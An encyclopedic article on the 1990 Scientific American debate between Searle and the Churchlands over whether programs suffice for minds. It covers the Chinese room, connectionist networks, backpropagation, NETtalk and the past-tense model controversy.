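# Connectionism and the 1990 Scientific American debate over whether brains run programs

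## Symbolic AI, the Chinese room and the return of neural networks

Connectionism is an approach to modelling cognition with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. These networks learn from examples rather than following rules written for the task. The rival approach, classical or symbolic AI, tries to build intelligence by having a computer manipulate symbols under explicit rules. People had long debated whether a symbol-manipulating machine could think when networks came back into fashion in the 1980s. The revival raised the question of whether objections to symbolic machines also applied to networks.

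In January 1990, *Scientific American* brought the dispute to general readers with a pair of articles under the heading "Artificial Intelligence: A Debate". In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, the philosopher John Searle argued that no program is enough for a mind, whatever hardware runs it. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in *Could a Machine Think?* that Searle assumes what he needs to prove, and that his argument doesn't apply to machines built more like brains. Following the debate requires knowing what a program is, why anyone expected one to think, and what had happened to that expectation by 1990.

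### Programs, Turing machines and Church's thesis

A program is a finite set of formal rules that determine each step of a computation. The rules are formal in that they identify symbols only by shape and position, not by what they mean. Alan Turing gave this idea its standard form in 1936 with an imaginary machine that has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state of the machine and a given symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move one square, and which state to enter next.

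A Turing machine can work with only two rules. In state A, if it reads a 1, it moves right and stays in A; if it reads a blank, it writes a 1 and halts. If it starts in state A at the left end of three 1s, it halts with four on the tape. A mathematician would call this adding one, but a shepherd could use the same machine to tally sheep, because the rules don't specify what the 1s stand for. Searle bases his argument on this feature of programs.

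Turing also showed that a single machine, now called the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape carries a coded copy of that machine's rules. An ordinary digital computer is in effect a universal machine with limited memory, and its program is the coded copy.

The other half of the theory came from the logician Alonzo Church. Church's thesis, as the Churchlands put it, is that every effectively computable function is recursively computable. A function is effectively computable if some rote procedure yields its output for a given input in finite time. It is recursively computable if a finite set of operations, applied to the input and then repeatedly to each result, yields the output in finite time. Multiplication, for instance, reduces to repeated addition. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "rote procedure" is an informal notion, but many lines of evidence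 support it. Turing showed that his machines can compute any recursively computable function. Together, Church's thesis and Turing's result imply that a computer with enough memory and time can work out anything a person can work out by rote.

The founders of classical AI reasoned from this that if some effectively computable function links everything a person perceives to everything the person then does, some program computes it. A computer running that program would respond to any question as a person would, so it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a human being. They thought all that remained was to find the function and write the program.

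The Churchlands' argument is weakest where it assumes that a rote procedure exists for human conversation. The Church-Turing thesis covers functions for which there is such a procedure, but it gives no reason to believe that human conversation is one of them. The Churchlands make this assumption openly, calling the human function "presumably effective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis, and Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*, takes a sentence of the Churchlands' as an example of the mistake. Searle did not press this objection. He grants that computers can simulate brains at some levels, but disputes what follows from a successful simulation.

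### Why the material seemed not to matter

Computers are not much like brains, so classical AI needed a reason to think this difference didn't matter. Philosophy of mind already had one in functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares such states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does, whether it is made of wood or iron. In the computational version of functionalism, the relevant role is in information processing.

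Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind depends on a system's organisation and not on the material it is made of. A functionalist has good reason to accept it, since different materials can fill the same causal role. Programs are an extreme case of this independence from material. Searle remarks that one could in principle build a computer from old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills.

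The Churchlands report that classical AI also answered the complaint about brains by arguing that neither a machine's material nor its internal design has any bearing on which function it computes, because machines of different design can run different programs and still turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The claim about design is much stronger than substrate independence. It makes the brain's organisation as irrelevant as its chemistry, so that only the pattern of responses matters. The Churchlands disagree with classical AI here because they think how a system computes the function matters a great deal.

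Searle's position on materials is also milder than his reputation suggests. He says that, for all anyone knows, a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But he denies that a material would think simply because it can run the right program.

### Dreyfus, Schank and the Chinese room

Classical AI's first results were good. Programs played checkers and chess, proved theorems, solved algebra problems and held simple dialogues. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early dissenter. He attacked the field's optimism in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and at greater length in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that the programs lacked people's vast store of unspoken background knowledge and the common sense to draw on the relevant part of it as circumstances change. Dreyfus accepted that some kind of artificial system might think, but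 he doubted that rules for handling symbols would be enough. According to the Churchlands, most AI researchers thought his criticism of a young field was shortsighted and carried on as before, expecting bigger machines and better programs to fill the gap.

By the late 1970s some of them believed they were filling it. At Yale, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson equipped programs with "scripts", stored outlines of what usually happens in a familiar setting such as a restaurant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies one of these programs, the Script Applier Mechanism (SAM), as Searle's example. Its task was to answer questions about a story when the story didn't state the answers. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a person will say no, and Schank's program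 could give the same answer by drawing on a restaurant script.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) targeted this work because he knew it best, but added that his argument would apply equally to any Turing machine simulation of the mind. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program also explains how people understand.

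Searle tested the theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. He reads no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first, and a third, with further rules for handing back certain shapes in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the shapes he returns answers, and the English rules the program. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

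Searle was not the first to imagine a person executing a program by hand. In 1948 Turing had described a "paper machine" for chess, a list of instructions in ordinary language that a person could follow without knowing the game, or even knowing that he was playing one. In Searle's version, the people outside the room also pass him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To them, his answers in the two languages are equally good. Yet he understands everything in English and, he says, nothing in Chinese, although for Chinese he has everything a program could give him. Schank's computer has no more than that, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

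If the Chinese room argument works, it refutes the claim that the program is sufficient for understanding. Searle was more guarded about the other claim, that programs explain how people understand. He wrote that he had not shown it to be false, but that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

The paper appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with comments from other researchers. Searle later put the number of comments at 26, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 27. He had already presented the argument at several universities, and he spends much of the article answering the objections he heard there, chiefly that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man inside does not.

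### The slowdown of classical AI

While philosophers argued over the Chinese room, classical AI ran into practical problems. The Churchlands write that in the late 1970s and early 1980s, faster machines and larger memories began to bring smaller gains. Simulations of how the visual system recognises objects took far longer than a real visual system does, even though signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Researchers also faced the problem with knowledge that Dreyfus had raised. A program needed an enormous store of facts to behave realistically, and the larger the store grew, the harder it became to find the relevant facts in time. Exhaustive search was too slow, and rules of thumb for relevance did poorly.

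The computer scientist John McCarthy disputed this history in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), a draft he wrote as the issue appeared. He called the Churchlands' statements about the lack of progress in AI mistaken and accused them of ignoring the field's scientific literature. He gave no counterexamples, so the letter does little to refute them. His complaint about sources had some basis, since the short reading list at the end of their article includes Turing's 1950 essay, Dreyfus, Daniel Dennett and two of their own books, but no technical report on any AI system. Their account of the slowdown is best read as the view of informed critics who had an alternative to recommend.

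### Neural networks, 1943 to 1990

Neural networks, the alternative to classical AI, were the older idea. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described idealised neurons that fire when enough of their inputs are active, and showed that networks of them can carry out logical operations. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if it fires when at least one is. Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, added learning with his perceptron, published in 1958. It learns from examples to sort patterns into classes by adjusting the strength of its connections when it makes an error.

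In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, cannot do. The standard example is "exclusive or", where a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the connections have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the unit fires when its total input exceeds a threshold *t*. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. It must not fire when both are off, so *t* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also fires when both are on, and no choice of weights can prevent this.

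An extra layer of units between input and output removes this limit. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had published a method for training layered networks in 1965, and Shun'ichi Amari had published another in 1967, but few people used them. The book helped to discourage the main American funding agencies, and AI turned to symbolic methods through the 1970s.

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield applied the mathematics of statistical mechanics to them, and Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard reintroduced the term "connectionist model". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection in a layered network contributed to an error. In the same year Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*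 (PDP), which gave the movement its other name. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, appeared on American breakfast television soon after.

By then, general intellectual journals were discussing the choice between the two approaches. In the Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Papert asked whether there is one AI or many, and in the next essay Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted "making a mind" with "modeling the brain". Critics of connectionism, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker, thought it put the achievements of the classical approach at risk.

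### The January 1990 pairing

Searle, at Berkeley, and the Churchlands, at San Diego, had evidently read each other's articles before publication. The Churchlands reply to Searle's "Chinese gym", a version of the Chinese room for neural networks in which a hall full of people replaces the single man. Searle rebuts the Churchlands' "luminous room", an analogy between meaning and light. His article came first in the issue, so the rebuttal appeared a few pages before the analogy.

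The two sides of the debate agree on several points. All three philosophers believe that some machines can think, if only because brains are machines of a kind. They also agree that passing the Turing test does not prove a machine thinks, and that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese.

Searle and the Churchlands disagree first about whether a program could ever suffice for a mind. Searle takes it as a logical truth that it could not. The Churchlands expect classical AI to fail, but on the evidence of its performance, and they insist that nobody can yet rule it out by argument. They also disagree about whether neural networks are programs. Searle holds that networks carry out computations an ordinary computer could also perform, so his argument applies to them as much as to Schank's machines. The Churchlands reply that it does not apply, because a network does not work by applying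 rules to symbols. The third dispute is whether likeness to the brain matters, and in what respect. The Churchlands look to the brain's parallel architecture and doubt that its chemistry is essential. Searle requires something with the brain's power to cause mental states, and holds that no machine gets that power just from the computation it performs.

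## How a connectionist network computes and learns

Whether Searle's argument applies to neural networks depends partly on how they compute. Each unit in a network has an activation, a number that corresponds loosely to a neuron's firing rate. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's activation, and a negative weight lowers it.

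### Units, weights and layers

A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection that carries it, then adds the results. If its inputs are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its total input *E* is:

*E* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An activation function converts this total into the unit's own output. In the simplest version, the unit outputs 1 if *E* is at least as large as its threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. Many networks of the 1980s used a smooth curve instead, called a sigmoid:

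output = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *E*))

The output is close to 0 when the total input is far below the threshold, 0.5 when the input equals the threshold, and close to 1 when the input is far above it. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) compare this curve to the firing rate of a neuron, which rises with its input and then levels off.

Most networks arrange their units in layers. Input units take their activations from outside, output units give the network's answer, and any units in between are called hidden units. The activations across a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and the connections to the next layer turn that vector into another one. The weights on the connections determine which function the whole network computes. The Churchlands contrast this vector transformation with symbol manipulation. They also point out that the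 units in a layer can all work at once, so a truly parallel network takes no longer with a hundred million units per layer than with four.

### A network for "exactly one of the two"

No single threshold unit can compute "exclusive or", the example used against perceptrons, but a network with two hidden units can. Hidden unit A fires if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.5, and hidden unit B fires if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1.5. The output unit fires if A − B is at least 0.5. Every weight is 1 except the one from B to the output unit, which is −1.

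| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A turns on when at least one input is on, and unit B turns on when both are. The output unit receives signals only from A and B. In both cases that need a "yes", A is on and B is off, so a single threshold is now enough. Hidden units such as A and B are useful because they can recode a problem in this way.

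### Learning from errors

Here a person chose the weights. Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure finds them from examples, provided there are no hidden units to train. If an output unit stays off when it should have fired, the procedure slightly raises the weights from all its active inputs and lowers its threshold. If the unit fires when it should have stayed off, the procedure slightly lowers those weights and raises the threshold. If some set of weights gets every example right, these corrections will eventually find such a set.

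The procedure needs a correct answer for each unit it trains, and the examples don't supply one for hidden units. They show that the output for inputs 1 and 0 should be 1, but not what A and B should do. Backpropagation gets round this by calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error at the output. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the squared difference between target and output, the adjustment for a weight leading into a sigmoid output unit is:

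change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × input

The factor output × (1 − output) is the slope of the sigmoid, which measures how sensitive the unit's output is to a change in its total input. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0 and a single connection with weight 0.5, and the input, target and learning rate are all 1. The total input is 0.5, so the output is about 0.622, which is 0.378 below the target. The slope is 0.622 × 0.378, or about 0.235. Multiplying the error by the slope gives 0.089, so the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.589. With the same input, the unit would now output about 0.643, slightly closer to the target.

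The product 0.089 is the unit's error signal. To find a hidden unit's error signal, the procedure multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. For example, if a hidden unit has an output of 0.5, and so a slope of 0.25, and feeds one output unit with an error signal of 0.089 through a weight of 0.5, its error signal is 0.089 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.011. The same calculation works back through any number of layers. Researchers dispute whether brains do anything similar.

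### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg used backpropagation to train NETtalk to pronounce English. English spelling has many regularities and many exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". Commercial speech systems of the time, such as DECtalk, used a look-up table for common and irregular words and pronunciation rules for the rest, but NETtalk had neither.

The network took in seven letters at a time and had to produce the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The network had 18,629 adjustable weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg simulated it with a program written in C on a conventional computer.

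The network represented letters and phonemes differently. Each letter had its own unit, which is a local representation. Each phoneme had a distributed representation, a pattern over several units that each help to represent many phonemes. Most of these units stood for features of how the mouth makes a sound. The "p" in "pet" and the "b" in "bet" have overlapping patterns because both are stops made with the lips, though only the "b" is voiced. The network's mistakes reflected this overlap. It often confused the "th" in "thesis" with the "th" in "these", which differ only in voicing.

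The first training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. Early in training, the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling when DECtalk's synthesiser played it. After 10 passes through the text the speech was understandable, and after 50 passes 95% of the phonemes were correct. On the child's next 439 words, which it had not trained on, the network got 78% of the phonemes right. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would get a five-letter word entirely right only about 29% of the time.

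In a second experiment, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98% on 1,000 common words. It then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words without further training, and 90% after five training passes through the dictionary. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82% on the 1,000 words. It had the same limit as the single unit in the "exclusive or" problem.

The networks could not have memorised the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the 80-unit network's weights held about 80,000 bits, whereas the dictionary needed nearly 2,000,000. The network also did not depend on particular connections. Its weights had an average size of 0.8, but random changes of up to 0.5 in either direction did little harm, and larger changes worsened performance only gradually.

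Sejnowski and Rosenberg also examined what NETtalk's hidden units did. A few had a clear role, such as responding only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. Three networks trained from different random starting points ended up with completely different weights. But when the researchers grouped letter-sound pairs by the hidden-unit activity each pair produced, the groupings were much the same in all three networks, with vowels entirely separate from consonants. Networks can therefore organise a task in the same way without having any particular weights in common. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not offer NETtalk as a model of how children learn to read, since children can already talk when they start learning.

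### The past-tense model

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland's chapter in the 1986 PDP volumes, examines a case that linguists regarded as evidence for rules in the mind. Young children often begin by using a few past tenses correctly, including irregular ones like "came" and "went". Later they also say "comed" or "goed", and only gradually return to the correct forms. They can also add "-ed" to an invented verb such as "rick". The usual explanation was that children discover a rule and apply it too widely.

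The model was simpler than NETtalk in that it had no hidden layer. It had 460 input units for the verb's stem, each connected to all 460 output units for the past tense, and it learned by the perceptron procedure. It coded each sound in a word together with its immediate neighbours. "Came", for example, became three overlapping triples: (word-start, "k", "a"), ("k", "a", "m") and ("a", "m", word-end). Each unit stood for a combination of three phonetic features that many such triples share, so this representation was also distributed.

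Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes through the list. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as the new verbs were added. For roughly the next 20 passes, the model favoured regularised forms over the correct ones. It then slowly recovered and by the end made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

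A smaller network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why this happens. It first learned one regular pattern and one exception about equally well. When Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on 17 regular patterns together with the exception, it began to treat the exception as regular. All the patterns share the same weights, so corrections from the 17 regular patterns outweighed those from the exception. Once the network made few errors on the regular patterns, they produced few corrections, and those from the exception could take effect. After 500 passes, the network got all 18 patterns right nearly every time.

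The drop in the full model's performance is due in large part to its training schedule, since it came exactly when the 410 verbs were added. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledge that the schedule exaggerates how abruptly a child's experience changes, but argue that children's vocabularies grow explosively at some point. The experiment shows that a system can overregularise without having a rule to overapply, but it is weaker evidence that children overregularise for the same reason.

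They also tested the model on 86 less common verbs that it had not been trained on, and it got over 90% of the phonetic features right. For "weep" and "cling", its candidate answers included "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged", so it had picked up some of the patterns among irregular verbs.

### Pinker and Prince's criticism

Thomas and McClelland (2007) treat the past-tense model as one of three important early connectionist models. It became a main target for critics. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince praised the model as unusually explicit and testable, but argued that it fails as an account of English and of how children learn the language.

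One criticism of the model concerns its score on new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland reported that it produced an answer above a chosen strength for 66 of the 72 regular verbs in the test set. The correct form was among the answers for 60 of those 66. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72, or 33%, from the same data. They included 12 verbs for which the model produced both the correct form and a wrong one, which Rumelhart and McClelland had not treated as failures. For six more verbs the model produced only wrong answers, and for another six, including "jump" and "pump", it produced no answer strong enough to count. Some of the errors were unlike anything a person would say, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail".

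Other objections concern how the model represents words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), but both break down into the same set of triples, so the model could not tell them apart. The model also receives only a verb's sound, so it cannot give "rang" for "ring" and "wrung" for "wring", because the two verbs sound the same.

A different coding scheme might fix these problems, but Pinker and Prince's deeper objection is that the model has nothing that stands for "any verb stem". A speaker who knows the regular rule can add "-ed" to a verb however strange it sounds. The model has only associations between particular features of sound, so it may fail to produce a past tense for a new verb that combines them in an unfamiliar way. Pinker and Prince propose that people memorise irregular forms and produce regular ones by rule. They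 argue that where the model's failings can be repaired at all, the repairs would bring back parts of the symbolic theory it was supposed to replace.

In reply, the connectionists McClelland and Patterson argued that rule theories predict that children acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. They reported that acquisition is gradual and that both sound and meaning matter, as network models predict. McClelland was defending a model he had helped build. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate, although they thought the model's core ideas had spread widely through language research.

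### Rule-like behaviour without written rules

These experiments interested philosophers because the networks behaved as if they followed rules that nobody had written into them. The past-tense model adds the right version of the regular ending to most new verbs, with a "t" sound in "walked" and a "d" sound in "jogged". But it stores what it has learned in 211,600 weights, none of which contains the instruction to add "-ed". Rumelhart and McClelland compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape results from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe the shape, but the wax does not contain the rule. They accepted that linguistic rules usefully describe what speakers do, and denied only that speakers must have those rules stored in their heads.

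The Churchlands apply the same point to thought in general. They regard symbol manipulation as a skill that a network may or may not learn, not as its basic way of working. This view leaves open whether the arithmetic of weights and activations is itself a program, as Searle's argument requires.

Pinker and Prince warn that finding no rules in a network's weights is not enough to show that the network works without them. Nobody can point to rules in the circuit diagram of a computer that is proving theorems either, yet the computer is running a program made of them. A network works without rules only if its states cannot be matched to the steps of a rule-based process. Pinker and Prince call the view that no such match exists "eliminative connectionism", and the view that networks are the hardware on which mental rules run "implementational connectionism". They thought the past-tense model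 fell between the two. It does not contain the standard rules of English grammar, but they found in it an unorthodox theory of how words work, which linguists could state and test like any other.

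## Searle's case that no program is enough for a mind

Whether a network's arithmetic counts as a program matters to this debate only if Searle is right that no program is enough for a mind. His 1990 article argues for this claim with a short derivation from axioms. He had already given nearly the same derivation on the radio in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle 1984), one of the BBC's Reith Lectures. The lecture states more exactly which premises each step needs.

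### Two questions about machines

Searle begins by separating two questions. The first is whether a machine can think. He answers yes, because if a machine is a physical system that can perform certain functions, then humans are biological machines, and they think. The second is whether a machine, whatever it is made of, could think just by running a program, and he answers no.

In the lecture, Searle denies only that running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is enough by itself for thinking. He accepts that an artefact could think. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being presumably would, because duplicating the causes duplicates the effects. He also accepts that a digital computer could think, since in a loose sense anything is a digital computer if it can be described as running some program. Even the pen on his desk, he says, runs the program "Stay there." In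 that sense brains are digital computers too, and they think.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, lists several of Searle's definitions of strong AI. In one, the programmed computer "really is a mind". In another, running the program is both sufficient for mental states and constitutive of them. A program is sufficient for a mind if whatever runs it has a mind, and constitutive of a mind if having a mind consists in running it. Anything constitutive is also sufficient, so Searle can refute both claims with one example of something that runs the program and doesn't understand.

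### The axioms and conclusions

The table gives the derivation in the order of the 1990 article, with some conclusions shortened. The right-hand column also draws on the lecture and the 1980 paper.

| | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic) | The definition of a program |
| Axiom 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics) | An obvious fact about minds |
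| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics | A logical truth |
| Conclusion 1 | Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds | Axioms 1, 2 and 3 |
| Axiom 4 | Brains cause minds | An empirical fact |
| Conclusion 2 | Anything else that causes minds needs causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains | Axiom 4 |
| Conclusion 3 | An artificial brain would have to duplicate the brain's specific causal powers, and could not do so just by running a program | Conclusions 1 and 2 |
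| Conclusion 4 | Human brains do not produce minds solely by running a program | Axiom 4 and conclusion 1 |

To see how conclusion 1 follows, suppose some program were sufficient for a mind. Anything running it would have a mind and so, by axiom 2, thoughts with content. But by axiom 1, running a program gives a system only syntax, and by axiom 3, syntax is not enough for content. So no program is sufficient for a mind.

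The 1990 wording needs two small changes to make the argument valid. Axiom 1 must mean that programs are purely formal, and axiom 2 must cover minds in general, since a computer's mind would not be a human one. Both points are in the lecture, where programs are "entirely defined" by their formal structure and "minds have mental contents". Once these changes are made, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject an axiom.

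Most critics reject axiom 3. The Churchlands complain that it carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it. But an argument with two premises that hardly anyone disputes and one that many people do is bound to depend mostly on the disputed one, so the complaint succeeds only if Searle has no independent reason for axiom 3.

### Why Searle calls axiom 3 a logical truth

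Searle illustrates axiom 2, that minds have mental contents, with his thoughts about the last presidential election. The words that go through his mind are about the election only because he knows English and attaches meanings to them, whereas Chinese symbols mean nothing to him. Axiom 3 relies on the distinction between formal elements, which have no meaning of their own, and mental contents, which do, so he calls the axiom "true by definition" at one level. He admits that he spent little time arguing for it, and says that anyone who imagines the opposite will run into inconsistencies, for instance when somebody reads the same symbols as chess moves.

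Axiom 3 does not follow from the definitions of syntax and semantics alone. Having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties by definition, yet any triangle that has one must have the other. Similarly, syntax and semantics could be different even if the right syntax always came with semantics. To rule that out, Searle needs a case of the right syntax without semantics.

The Chinese room is supposed to be that case, though Searle describes its role in two ways. In 1990 he writes that the room "demonstrated" the point, but in the lecture he calls it a parable that reminds people of something they knew all along. His argument needs the room to be a demonstration, which makes axiom 3 only as secure as the claim that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Some critics reject that claim and argue that the room as a whole understands it.

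### What Searle does not claim

Searle follows conclusion 1 with four remarks about its scope. He says he has not tried to prove that computers cannot think, since brains are computers in the loose sense, or that only biological systems can think. Brains are the only things we know of that think, but he regards the wider issue as "up for grabs". *Searle on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Murphy, 2018) quotes a passage from another of Searle's papers that goes further. There he says that whether silicon chips, transistors or some unknown chemical could duplicate the causal powers of neurons is "a factual question" that philosophy alone cannot settle.

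Searle's other two remarks clarify which thesis he is attacking. Strong AI holds that a suitably programmed computer must be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running the program. He claims to have refuted only this thesis, not the weaker one that such a computer might be thinking.

Searle thinks the Churchlands missed this. As he reads them, they take strong AI to be the claim that computers might turn out to think, and they take him to be denying it on grounds of common sense. His reading has some support, because the Churchlands do present classical AI as a research programme resting on an "interesting assumption" that may or may not be true. But their version also lets his opponents give up the claim that thinking is by definition running a program, and say instead that running the right program produces a mind as a fact of nature. To answer that claim, Searle has to show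 that a program is the wrong kind of thing to produce anything, as he tries to do in his reply about light.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle illustrates his case mainly with the difference between simulating a process and duplicating it. At least some kinds of thirst begin when angiotensin II, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids), acts on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and neurons there fire. Searle grants that a programmer could simulate all this accurately "down to the last synapse". A programmer could also simulate petrol burning in an engine or a stomach digesting pizza, but the first simulation won't move a car and the second won't digest any pizza. In the lecture, his examples are that simulating a rainstorm in the Home Counties doesn't make anyone wet and simulating a warehouse fire in East London doesn't burn anything down. A simulation reproduces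 the formal pattern of a process, and Searle sees no reason to expect it to produce the effects too.

Searle applies this argument to every kind of thought. Some sceptics allow that a computer might understand Chinese or think about numbers, but insist that it could never fall in love or have a sense of humour. AI researchers complain that these critics move the goalposts whenever a program succeeds. Searle agrees, and thinks the sceptics have conceded too much. On his view, a computer that prints the answer to a sum has not thought about arithmetic, just as one that prints "I love you, Suzy" is not in love. In his football comparison, the computer is "not playing that game", rather than stopping short of the goal line.

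However, digestion may be the wrong comparison. Digestion physically changes food, which no calculation can do. Adding two numbers produces information, and a simulated adding machine gives the same sum as a real one. If understanding is more like adding than digesting, a good enough simulation of it might be real understanding.

Searle would deny that the computer adds in the full sense. The zeros and ones inside it, he says in the lecture, "don't even stand for numbers". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting view as one on which computers perform only "as-if" calculation. This answer is consistent, but it relies on axiom 3 and so cannot be further evidence for it. The engine and stomach examples show that some simulations lack the effects of the original. Nobody disputes this, but defenders of strong AI then have to explain why minds should be different. Functionalists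 can answer that a program might play the causal role that makes a state mental.

### The charge of hidden dualism

Searle argues that people mistake simulated minds for real ones, although nobody makes that mistake about storms. He attributes this partly to behaviourism, the doctrine that a scientific psychology must confine itself to observable behaviour. He thinks the Turing test preserves the temptation to infer a mind from the right behaviour alone. He also blames dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AI researchers often attack dualism, but Searle argues that they hold a strong form of it. If the mind is a program, and a program has no essential connection to any particular hardware, then the mind has no essential connection to the brain. He groups strong AI with the opposition to Copernicus, Galileo and Darwin, as a late refusal to treat humans as part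 of nature.

Searle's charge that strong AI is a form of dualism is overstated. A traditional dualist believes that a mind is something non-physical. A functionalist thinks every mind needs a physical system, but that more than one kind of system can carry it. A doorstop can likewise be made of wood or iron, and that doesn't make it non-physical. Searle is right that strong AI makes biology irrelevant to what a mind is, but its supporters openly accept this, and calling it dualism gives them no new reason to doubt it.

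Searle has also been accused of dualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Dennett and others found dualist tendencies in his rule that one should "always insist on the first-person point of view" when studying the mind. Searle replied that brain processes cause consciousness, which is an ordinary biological phenomenon that exists in the brain itself. He calls this position "biological naturalism". According to the encyclopedia, a sympathetic reader could see it as combining dualism with the theory that mental states are brain states, and an unsympathetic reader could see it as wavering between them.

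### From "brains cause minds" to causal powers

Searle uses "brains cause minds" to mean that processes inside the brain are the entire cause of mental processes. He had put this more carefully in 1980, writing that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something.

Conclusion 4 follows from this premise and conclusion 1. If human brains produced minds solely by running a program, that program would be enough for a mind, but by conclusion 1 no program is. Conclusion 4 still allows that brains run programs, and Searle says they do. A program could even be a necessary part of how brains produce minds.

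Searle explains Conclusion 2 by comparing engines. If a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power, though its mechanism may differ. He says the conclusion leaves the mechanism open in the same way. Martians with nothing but green slime in their heads could have minds, provided the slime had causal powers equal to those of a human brain. On this reading, "causal powers equivalent to those of brains" means whatever power it takes to cause a mind. The conclusion is then true but trivial, and it would not help an engineer decide what to build.

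Searle uses a stronger phrase in conclusion 3, where he says an artificial brain would have to duplicate the "specific causal powers" of brains. If that means the particular powers by which brains produce minds, the conclusion doesn't follow, because axiom 4 makes brain processes sufficient for a mind, not necessary. Similarly, a match and a bolt of lightning can each start a fire without working the same way. The lecture requires only equivalent powers, which keeps the step valid. But then the informative part of conclusion 3 is that running a program isn't enough, which repeats conclusion 1.

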